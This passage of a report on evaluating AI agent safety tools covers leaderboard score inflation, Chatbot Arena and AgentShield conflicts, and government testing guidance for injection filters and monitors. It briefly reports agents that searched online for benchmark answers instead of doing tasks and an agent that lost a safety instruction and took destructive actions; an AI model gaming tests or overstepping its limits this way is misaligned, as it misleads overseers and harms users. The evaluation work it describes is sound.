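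Field data can reveal failures that benchmark designers didn't think to test. The survey cites real incidents in which an agent's software summarised a long history and dropped a safety instruction, such as one to ask before acting, and the agent then took destructive actions. None of the 40 benchmarks tested for this. Records from a deployed product can also show how many alerts staff receive, which legitimate tasks the tool blocks, and whether users switch it off.

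Field data is much less reliable for measuring missed attacks, because an attack that nobody notices never enters the records. Suppose a tool detects and stops a share d of attacks, every other attack succeeds, and staff later discover a share r of those successes. Then

Recorded success rate = (1 − d) × r ÷ [d + (1 − d) × r]

Take two companies that each face 1,000 attacks, with r = 10%:

| Attacks stopped | Successes discovered | Attacks on record | Recorded success rate | True success rate |
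|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 40 | 640 | 6% | 40% |
| 300 | 70 | 370 | 19% | 70% |

Both records greatly understate the danger, and the company with the weaker tool appears to face fewer attacks. Reviewing a random sample of runs without alerts would correct this in principle. But if one task in 1,000 contains an attack and the tool misses 5% of attacks, a review of 1,000 runs would probably find no missed attacks. Planting a known number of harmless test attacks measures the detection rate more precisely, though only for attacks like the planted ones.

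A randomised comparison, in which chance decides which users get the tool, avoids some of these problems because both groups should face similar attacks, including unseen ones. The company must look for harm the same way in both groups, for example by counting confirmed fraudulent payments. If it relied on the tool's own alerts, it would find more attacks in the group that has the tool.

Such a comparison works better for measuring wrongful blocks than rare attacks. Detecting a fall in task completion from 80% to 78% takes about 6,500 independent tasks per group, by the earlier formula for two separate groups. If one task in 1,000 contains an attack, detecting a fall in ASR from 20% to 10% takes about 235,000 tasks per group, whereas a benchmark needs 199 attack cases per condition.

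A company that doesn't want to leave users unprotected can introduce the tool in stages and use the users who don't have it yet as the comparison group. A simple before-and-after comparison would confuse the tool's effect with changes in attackers' behavior. The company could also run the tool at first without letting it block anything. Staff could then count the legitimate actions it would have stopped, but they would not learn how agents and users respond to a block.

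## Public leaderboards

A buyer who can't run a randomised comparison can look up a safety tool on a public leaderboard, a ranking that its organisers update as new entries arrive. A leaderboard's main advantage over a single paper is that all entries follow the same rules, so nobody has to copy a rival's score from another experiment. Comparisons under shared rules are otherwise rare. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, looked at nine agent benchmarks and found only two on which earlier work had run at least four of their chosen models in the same scaffold. Repeated use also gives organisers and readers many chances to notice faults in a test.

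A well-known leaderboard gives developers a reason to raise their rank without improving their product. They can submit many versions and publish only the best score, or tune a tool to the test cases, especially if the cases have leaked. Organisers can also make a ranking less reliable by leaving outdated entries in it or by selling one of the ranked products.

### How choosing the best entry inflates its score

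Suppose a developer enters five versions of a filter, each with a true ASR of 20%, and each score comes from 400 independent cases. Each score then has a standard error of about 2 points, so some versions will score better than others by luck. If the developer publishes only the best result, the published ASR will be about 17.7% on average, 2.3 points below the true rate.

For n equally good entries with independent, normally distributed errors,

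Expected overstatement = e(n) × SE

where e(n) is the average value of the highest of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. For five draws it is 1.16. The overstatement grows quickly at first and then slowly:

| Entries | Expected overstatement if SE = 2 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 27 | 4.0 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

Entries tested on the same cases tend to be lucky or unlucky together, which reduces the overstatement of the top score. If their errors have correlation ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the best of five scores is about 1.6 points too high.

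In practice, versions usually differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer also tends to select a better version. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the standard error is also 2, the top scorer of five will score about 3.3 points above the average version. Half of that lead comes from higher quality and the rest from luck. Testing the winner on new cases removes the luck. Rerunning the old cases removes only part of it, because a version that happened to suit those cases will suit them again.

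Luck also inflates the top score on a leaderboard when every developer enters only once. If seven products were equally good and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the leader's score would be about 2.7 points too high on average.

### Evidence from Chatbot Arena

The best evidence of selective submission comes from a chatbot leaderboard. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers.

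Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many unreleased versions under anonymous names, and that the organisers didn't require them to publish every score. Meta had 27 such versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had ten. They found none from academic labs.

To measure the benefit, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

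LMArena, the company behind the leaderboard, disputed several of the findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference between their scores could be due to chance. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the better of two scores benefits from chance differences.

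The size of the effect is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for twenty in another. LMArena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, or a standard error of about 11. With errors that large, the best of 50 equally good entries would score about 24 points too high. LMArena also argued that fresh votes remove the bias over time, which is true of the part due to luck.

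Companies also gain an advantage from access to the test material, because a company that serves its own model sees every prompt that Arena's visitors send to it. When Singh and colleagues entered three versions instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also found that raising the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes. The result is still good evidence that tuning to one kind of test can raise a score much more than it raises general ability.

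The researchers also had an interest in the outcome. Most of the team worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, while LMArena was defending its own product. The analysis of contests and the copied-model experiment are still useful because other people can check the reasoning and numbers.

Llama 4 also showed that the tested model may not be the one users get. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, an experimental version ranked second with longer, livelier answers that seemed tuned to please voters, while the public version answered differently. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) requires developers who want a score published before release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

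Arena has adopted some of the other proposals. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that the organisers had quietly stopped showing to voters, but the official list of retired models had only 47. In a later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises a public list of all retired models. Arena also marks the score of a model tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. But it hasn't adopted the main proposal, which was to publish every score permanently. Developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately.

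### Four leaderboards and what they rank

Most AI leaderboards rank models or complete agents. HAL, from Princeton University, ranks agents on nine public benchmarks and has separate pages for the reliability measures by Rabanser and colleagues. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry and research consortium MLCommons, grades chat models. It compares how often eight open-weight models give unsafe responses to 264 harmful requests, with and without a jailbreak.

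AITE is a new NIST programme for testing models on data their developers have never seen. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the programme's first three tasks are image analysis for quantum science, genomics and public safety, so it doesn't yet test agent safety. Of the four leaderboards, only AgentShield ranks safety tools, scoring seven products on 537 cases.

| | HAL reliability pages | MLCommons v1.0 | AITE | AgentShield |
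|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it ranks | Models acting as agents | Chat models | Image-analysis models | Safety tools |
| Who runs the tests | Princeton researchers | MLCommons | NIST | The maintainer, with a separate procedure for one product |
| Hidden cases | No | Yes, but based on public requests | Yes | No |
| Records of runs | HAL publishes encrypted traces | Approved auditors and researchers only | No stated plan to publish | Results for each case |
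| Intervals | In the paper, not in the safety ranking | Not in the hazard results | Planned | None in the ranking |
| Possible interests | OpenAI and Google donated model access | Some authors work for companies with ranked models | NIST sells no ranked model | The maintainer runs the top product |

Princeton University's HAL is the most open of these leaderboards. Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of 21,730 agent runs, including every call to a language model. They found in the logs that some agents had searched for the benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task, and that one customer-service scaffold contained leaked test data, so they removed that scaffold's results. OpenAI and Google, whose models HAL ranks, gave the project free access to their models, and HAL's home page discloses this.

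The safety ranking is much less informative than the logs. In Princeton University's *Safety on GAIA*, nine of the twelve entries have an overall safety score of 1.00, but the table numbers them from 1 to 9. The first and third entries both have perfect scores on every safety measure, though the first completed only 28.1% of its tasks and the third 74.7%. By the Wilson formula, an agent with no violations in all 165 GAIA tasks could still have a true violation rate of up to 2.3%. An LLM judge assigns the scores. The tasks are ordinary ones without attackers, so the scores provide no evidence about resistance to injections.

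MLCommons reports that the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% without a jailbreak to 18.7% with one. It withholds each model's results for individual hazards, such as violent crime, because it can't yet calculate suitable margins of error. This is sensible because, with 24 requests per hazard, a single response changes a model's rate of unsafe responses without jailbreaks by 4 percentage points.

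A Google DeepMind employee co-wrote the paper, and two of the eight models are Google's. However, MLCommons chose the models by a written rule based mainly on download numbers, which limited Maple and colleagues' freedom to favour a company. They also say the benchmark can test a model combined with safety controls. Comparing that combination with the same model alone would measure what the controls add.

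AITE has the strictest separation between developers and test data, but few results so far. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), it started in July with three tests and results from one model, and its planned leaderboard will include measures of uncertainty. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that performance on AITE's small number of tasks may differ from performance on new data. The same warning applies to a ranking of safety tools, however well the organisers hide the test cases.

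### AgentShield and its maintainer's product

AgentShield's maintainer, doronp, also runs AgentGuard, which ranks first on the leaderboard with 98.4 points. The next product has 87.6. doronp disclosed the connection in a Hacker News post announcing the benchmark, but the leaderboard page doesn't mention it. The page describes the benchmark as fair and offers to test other products independently.

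doronp tested AgentGuard with a special protocol instead of the standard connection to the test software. The vendor first publishes a hash of its model, which is a short code computed from the model's files. An authority then releases a random number that selects the test cases, and the vendor runs them on its own computers and returns signed results.

This procedure makes it harder to choose favourable cases or secretly replace the model. It doesn't prove that the committed model produced the answers, because a signature shows only who signed the results and whether they changed afterwards. The vendor also knew all the public cases in advance and could have tuned the product to them. If the maintainer also acts as the authority, the same person controls both sides of the protocol.

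AgentGuard's score may still be correct. The cases and scoring code are public, so rivals can check their own results and propose corrections. But a buyer should treat its first-place ranking as a vendor's claim until someone without a stake in the result has tested AgentGuard on new cases.

The scoring formula has a useful feature, a penalty for blocking legitimate requests. If FPR is the false positive rate as a fraction,

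Penalty = 40 × FPR^1.3

Deepset's detector, which ranked second, wrongly flagged 24 of 65 legitimate requests (37%) and lost 11 points for these errors. This penalty never exceeds 40 points, and the rest of the score depends only on the attack categories and speed, so a tool that instantly blocked everything would score 60 and rank above three of the seven products.

The 65 legitimate requests are also a small sample for such an important part of the score. AgentGuard flagged none of them, but its actual false positive rate could be as high as 5.6%. StackOne Defender leads Lakera Guard by 79.8 to 79.4, and would have fallen behind if it had wrongly flagged one more request. The requests cover subjects such as medicine, history and creative writing, so they may not show how often a product would block an agent's legitimate payment or email.

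Another product, LLM Guard, has no results in four categories, including the one for legitimate requests. It still has a total score and is ranked last, so a reader can't tell whether its rank reflects poor protection or missing tests.

### Requirements for entries and test cases

Organisers should run every test themselves and use the same procedure for all entries. A developer who runs the test can repeat it until the score looks good, or take more care over the settings than a rival would. *I published my benchmark scores. Your turn* announces a scoreboard, which had one entry at the time, where vendors submit their own results for tools that control an agent's network traffic.

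The test suite behind that scoreboard had grown from 72 to 151 cases. Scores on the two versions may differ only because the cases changed, so a leaderboard needs versioned rules. The version number should cover the cases, harness, judge and agent model. Providers may change a model without announcing it, and Kapoor and colleagues found that services which resell access to a model may supply a compressed version. If organisers change anything that could affect scores, they should retest the current entries or start a new ranking.

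Submission limits reduce both selection and tuning. Singh and colleagues suggest allowing each provider about three private versions at a time. If the three versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the best score will still be about 1.7 points too high on average. Publishing all the scores therefore matters more than the exact limit, because readers can see how many attempts the best score was chosen from.

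A limit on submissions is useful even if every score is public. If a developer submits two filters that differ in one rule, the difference between their scores shows whether that rule helps on the hidden cases. After enough submissions, the developer can tune the filter to those cases without seeing any of them. Organisers can offer a separate practice set to developers who need frequent feedback.

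Hidden cases make it harder to memorise the test, but organisers have to replace them regularly because every test gives a developer some information, and a safety tool that runs as an online service receives the cases themselves. MLCommons left closed models out of its first release partly for this reason, since with open models it could control where the requests were stored.

Each version of the leaderboard needs an unprotected baseline, so that a tool gets no credit for attacks the model resists on its own. AMTSO's *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026), a draft from a standards group for security product testing, asks testers to record the model's own refusals separately from the product's actions. A baseline also shows whether new cases are as difficult as the old ones. If the unprotected agent's ASR falls from 40% to 20% when organisers replace the cases, a similar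 fall for a protected agent is not evidence that its safety tool improved.

### Requirements for published results

A ranking should let readers sort by at least ASR, benign utility, utility under attack, false positive rate and delay. It can also show a combined score if readers can see the formula. Because AgentShield has a separate column for legitimate requests, a buyer can see that the second-ranked product would flag more than a third of them.

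Each score also needs an interval, and entries that the test can't separate should share a rank. Shared ranks are hard to assign when ties overlap. Suppose three tools have ASRs of 10%, 13% and 16%, and the test can detect only differences of at least 4 points. The first tool ties with the second and the second with the third, but the first is clearly better than the third. One solution is to set a tool's rank to one plus the number of tools that are clearly better. The first two tools then share first place and the third ranks second.

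Public traces let outsiders find problems that a total score doesn't show, such as agents searching for the answers, but they can also leak the test cases. HAL encrypts its trace files and publishes the decryption program. This keeps the answers out of automatically collected training data, though developers can still decrypt and read them. That compromise suits a leaderboard whose cases are already public. Organisers who keep their cases hidden can publish the traces after they retire the cases.

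Organisers should state next to the ranking who pays for it and whether anyone involved has a stake in an entry, because few buyers will see a disclosure in a forum post. If an organiser enters its own product, someone independent should test it, or the organiser should list it separately without a rank. The same rule should apply to companies that supply test data. AITE, for example, accepts datasets from outside organisations, and a company would have an advantage if it entered a model in a test built from its own data.

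Corrections matter because even careful organisers make mistakes. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, HAL's automatic scoring gave the best agent 77.8%. Manual checks raised this to 95.5%, and Princeton University declared the benchmark solved. Outside readers also found an error in how an early version of the paper by Rabanser and colleagues calculated consistency. A public log of changes should give the old score, the new score and the reason for the change, so that people who relied on the old score can reconsider.

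Entries and benchmarks also need a retirement date or rule. HAL has paused adding new models, so the best agent in its tables may no longer be the best available. A safety tool's result becomes outdated when its developer changes the tool, when few people still use the agent model in the test, or when almost no attack succeeds against the unprotected agent. Organisers should move outdated results to a dated archive rather than delete them, so that readers can still see failures and check whether a developer's products have improved.

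### Hidden cases and outside checking

Keeping a test secret prevents developers from tuning their tools to it, but also hides the test's faults. Readers could not have detected the undelivered attacks in the "Silent Failures" audit from the scores alone. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluators" for organisations that hide all or part of their evaluation. Readers have to trust such an evaluator's competence as well as its honesty.

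Maple and colleagues argue that developers can train on public test cases and tune a model to satisfy a public judge. Publishing jailbreaks could also help real attackers. MLCommons therefore publishes its methods, scoring rules and overall results, but shares the attacks, responses and human labels only with approved auditors. So far, one member organisation has reviewed the attack software. An auditor from outside the consortium would provide stronger assurance.

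A fault in the MLCommons benchmark shows why auditors need access to its secret list of attacks. MLCommons used one of the eight models it graded to write some of the attacks, which may have made that model look more vulnerable. MLCommons noticed the overlap after the test, disclosed it and calculated that it couldn't have changed the grade. Outsiders couldn't have found the overlap without seeing the list.

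Summary figures allow some checks without access to the cases. Maple and colleagues report that, on a human-labelled sample, the automated judge wrongly marked 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. At those rates, it would have marked at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses as unsafe, however many were actually safe. It marked only 18.7% as unsafe under attack, so its error rates must have been lower on the benchmark than on the sample, perhaps because the sample contained more difficult responses. Readers therefore cannot use the published error rates to correct the benchmark's results.

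Organisers can reduce the conflict by delaying publication. Before a test begins, they publish a hash of the hidden cases. When they replace the cases, they release the old ones with the traces, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that these were the cases used. Outsiders can then look for undelivered attacks and scoring errors, but they may find them only months after buyers have relied on the ranking.

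A public sample written by the same people and in the same way as the hidden cases lets outsiders inspect the harness and can give earlier evidence of tuning. Suppose an unprotected agent has an attack success rate of 40% on both sets, each with 300 independent cases. With a safety tool, the same agent has a rate of 3% on the public set and 12% on the hidden set. The 9-point gap is more than four times its standard error, so the developer has probably tuned the tool to the public cases. In that case, the hidden score is the better guide for a buyer.

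Attack cases that would be dangerous to publish even after they are retired still need a confidential audit. The auditors should have no stake in a ranked product, choose which runs to inspect, and be free to publish the faults they find without describing the attacks.

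## Written guidance for evaluators

Leaderboard operators and developers who publish scores each set their own rules. Government institutes have begun to write guidance for everyone who tests AI systems, but it is mostly voluntary, and little of it covers safety tools for agents.

### NIST AI 800-2

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says the draft covers both language models and agents. It is meant mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or independently test them. NIST took comments until 31 March and doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December.

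The draft has three parts and a glossary, and the first part covers choosing what to measure. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, then document whether each benchmark measures that directly or only something related. NIST considers automated benchmarks best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Attacks on agents change, so by this standard a fixed benchmark is poorly suited to predicting security against future attackers.

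The second part covers running the test. Its design principles are comparable conditions, similarity to real use, cost control, and getting the best performance from the system. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026) describes two of the practical measures. Evaluators can put canary strings (unique character sequences) in the test material to check later whether a model saw it during training. They can also give every agent the same budget, such as a weighted total of 500,000 input and output tokens (the word fragments that models process).

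When a test with a token budget includes a safety tool, the evaluator should state whether the tool's tokens count toward the budget. If they do, a monitor that adds 15% to a task that normally takes 450,000 tokens raises the total to 517,500, and an agent with a smaller budget runs out before it finishes. Benign utility then falls even if the monitor blocks nothing.

The third part recommends that evaluators report uncertainty, share their settings and results, and limit their claims to what the benchmark tested. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

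### What the Princeton researchers want added

The four researchers who wrote Princeton University's comment approve of the draft's structure, but point out that it focuses on what models can do. They want NIST to treat reliability as a separate objective with four parts:

- Consistency: the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness: it copes with reworded requests, changed data formats and software errors.
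- Predictability: its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- Safety: it stays within set limits, and any violations are mild.

The draft treats the number of runs per task as a trade-off between cost and precision. The researchers would make repeated runs a basic requirement and have evaluators reword prompts, reorder data fields and cause tool errors.

The researchers say that the draft contains nothing about asking agents how confident they are. Confidence matters for safety tools too, because a monitor that refers doubtful actions to the user helps only if those are the actions it would misjudge. Scoring errors especially distort measures of how well confidence matches accuracy, because an agent that solves a task but is marked wrong by a faulty answer key looks overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known scoring errors from tau-bench, predictability improved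 for almost every agent.

The researchers consider transcripts essential for safety claims as well as useful for reproducing a result. In tau-bench transcripts, they found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all models. The final scores did not show this.

These proposals would improve the draft, but they wouldn't make it a guide to testing security. The researchers are recommending their own framework. Its robustness tests cover accidental changes, not attacks, so an agent could pass all of them and still follow an instruction hidden in an email.

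### The international network's document

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance, *Best Practice*. The guidance builds on the NIST draft and is meant for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests.

The network excludes safeguard testing, even when automated, and doesn't refer readers to other guidance on it. It also excludes agent evaluations, although it says many of its practices apply to them. For agents, it cites four sources: NIST AI 800-2, an example protocol from the independent evaluator METR, the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Neither the reliability study nor the checklist was written for testing defences against attackers.

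Several of the network's practices still apply to tests of safety tools. Evaluators should calculate how many cases they need, try a few before starting the full run, and compare an LLM judge with human labels on a representative sample. They should keep the judge's logs as well as the agent's, and record the model version, provider and code version. They should also document whether the model's built-in safeguards were on. Otherwise, a safety tool could get credit for attacks that the provider's own filter stopped.

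The most specific advice is about tuning. The network recommends dividing test items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. These percentages are only a starting point, and the number of items in each set matters more.

This advice is hard to follow with a benchmark such as AgentDojo, which pairs every user task with every attacker goal. A random split of the cases would put the same attacker goals in both the tuning and final sets. If a developer instead held back a quarter of the user tasks and a quarter of the attacker goals, only about 40 of the original 629 cases would combine a new task with a new goal. Even if no attack succeeded in 40 independent cases, the true attack success rate could be almost 9%. A developer who tunes a filter on AgentDojo therefore needs another benchmark, or newly written cases, for the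 final score.

### Safeguard principles and safety cases

The UK's AI Security Institute has published guidance on safeguards against misuse, meaning measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must withstand, and what the developer is assuming.
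2. Describe the safeguards, including any that keep attackers from getting access and any that maintain protection over time.
3. Collect evidence, such as red-teaming, static tests and automated attacks, and have outsiders either gather it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new attacks will appear.
5. Write a justification that the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share it with outside reviewers.

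A template turns these steps into questions for developers. For an agent that pays bills, a developer might answer the first question by requiring that no email can cause a payment to an account the user hasn't approved, even if the sender knows which filter the agent uses. A test can then show that the filter fails this requirement, whereas almost any result is compatible with a claim that the filter "reduces attacks".

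The steps need some adapting because the institute assumes the attacker is the user. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim and the attacker may have no account, so banning suspicious users wouldn't help.

The fifth step is based on a safety case, which the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe in a particular use. The institute and its partners wrote an example for a hypothetical developer. In this example, red-teamers first estimate how much effort attackers need to get past the safeguards. A risk model then combines this estimate with evidence about the AI model's dangerous abilities and the likely attackers to predict how much misuse the safeguards would prevent. The developer compares the remaining risk with a limit set in advance and keeps measuring it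 after release.

A simplified version for an injection filter could work as follows. Suppose a bank expects 2,000 attacks a month, loses 500 euros on average when one succeeds, and accepts losses of up to 10,000 euros a month. Then

Highest acceptable ASR = 10,000 ÷ (2,000 × 500) = 1%

The Wilson formula requires 381 independent attack cases with no successes to support this figure. The calculation also shows which assumptions the argument depends on. If attackers found a method that worked and sent ten times as many emails, the limit would fall to 0.1%. The number of attacks and the average loss may be little more than guesses, but reviewers can challenge them once the bank has written them down.

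*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work. It recommends that companies report results on shared benchmarks, including false positive rates on harmless prompts and how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards. It also recommends that companies report separately on each major way they offer a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms.

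Two other documents come closer to covering agent safety tools. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices, one of which is validating the monitors that watch agents. However, it addresses agents that exceed their limits without anyone instructing them to, and its definition of an incident excludes actions directed by an attacker. The AMTSO draft mentioned with leaderboards covers agentic security products, but it comes from a standards group for security testing, not a government.

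### How the documents compare

The table gives the closest recommendation in each document. A dash means that the main recommendations don't cover the subject.

| | NIST AI 800-2 draft | Princeton comment | International network | UK safeguard guidance | GovAI report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baselines | Comparable conditions across models | – | Human or AI baselines, depending on the purpose | – | Shared benchmarks across companies |
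| Repeated runs | Number of runs weighed against cost | Required for every task | Several runs per item | – | – |
| Trade-offs | Cost of the evaluation | Severity of failures alongside accuracy | Cost against statistical power | – | False positives on harmless prompts |
| Adaptive tests | Worst-case behaviour, as an emerging practice | Accidental changes only | Out of scope | Red-teaming and automated attacks | How easily attackers can bypass safeguards |
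| Disclosure | Settings, results per item, transcripts | Transcripts and variation between runs | Settings recorded and full logs kept | Justification shared with reviewers, perhaps published in redacted form | Results for each way of offering the model |

NIST, the network and the UK institute want evaluators to state the purpose of a test before running it. All five documents recommend reporting more than a single score. NIST, the Princeton researchers and the network say evaluators should also measure random variation. The UK institute and the GovAI report recommend that developers reassess safeguards after release.

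Some recommendations appear in only one document. The network suggests proportions for dividing test items, the Princeton researchers want agents to state their confidence, and the GovAI report recommends reporting false positive rates.

The main gap for agent safety tools is that the documents on agents contain little about attackers, while those on safeguards deal with users who ask for harmful help. A developer of an injection filter could combine the two groups, but would still have to add three checks that none of the five documents includes among its main recommendations: running the same agent without the filter, measuring utility under attack, and confirming that the agent read the injection.

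### How binding the guidance is

None of the five documents is binding. The closest thing to an official requirement is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which concerns models. The network notes that the code requires evaluations to be internally valid, applicable to real conditions and reproducible. Signing the code is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

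Voluntary guidance can become binding through contracts. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that US government contractors must now implement NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and that some purchases also require its supply chain guidance. Guidance on AI testing could become binding in the same way. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, NIST and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the US government's purchasing, plan to write evaluation guidelines and checklists for other agencies. The GSA has also drafted a contract clause that would give the government a right to test suppliers' AI systems.

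NIST is still adding drafts, and in November it requested comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now write instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, as Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. NIST's AI centre, CAISI, was renamed CAISSI for the same reason.

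### Common rules or freedom to choose

Common rules would make scores easier to compare. Requiring everyone to report the attack success rate after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, for example, would remove one of the differences between the injection results that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have published. They would also make it harder for developers to choose whichever baseline or metric makes their product look best.

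The argument against fixed procedures is that the right test depends on the use. In August 2026, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* proposed a four-stage method in which each organisation designs an assessment around its own goals, because AI has too many uses for one procedure. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights adds that once a framework is established, "questions become checkboxes", and companies may prove they completed an assessment without having assessed the right risk.

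Fixed rules can also preserve tests that no longer work. If regulators in 2024 had required an attack success rate below 5% on AgentDojo's standard attack, some of today's models would pass with no safety tool. Even good advice can be wrong for a different kind of test. The network's rule against tuning on the final test items is right for the developer of a filter, but it would be wrong for the attacker in an adaptive test. That test should measure how often an attacker succeeds after repeated attempts on the same target, and the rule would forbid those attempts.

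Rules about disclosure are less likely to become outdated than rules about methods, because evaluators can report the baseline, the number of attempts, the attacker's budget and the false positive rate whichever benchmark they use. But a developer can fully disclose a weak test, and a buyer without expertise may not notice that it is weak. For high-risk uses such as payments, regulators or large buyers could therefore also require outsiders to run an adaptive test, and review the test's minimum budget every year.

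Researchers can test whether written guidance improves evaluations. A NIST report sketches how to assess whether an AI standard achieves its goals. For safety tools, researchers could give the guidance to one of two groups of evaluators, have both groups test the same products, and see whose scores better predict how the products perform against new attacks.
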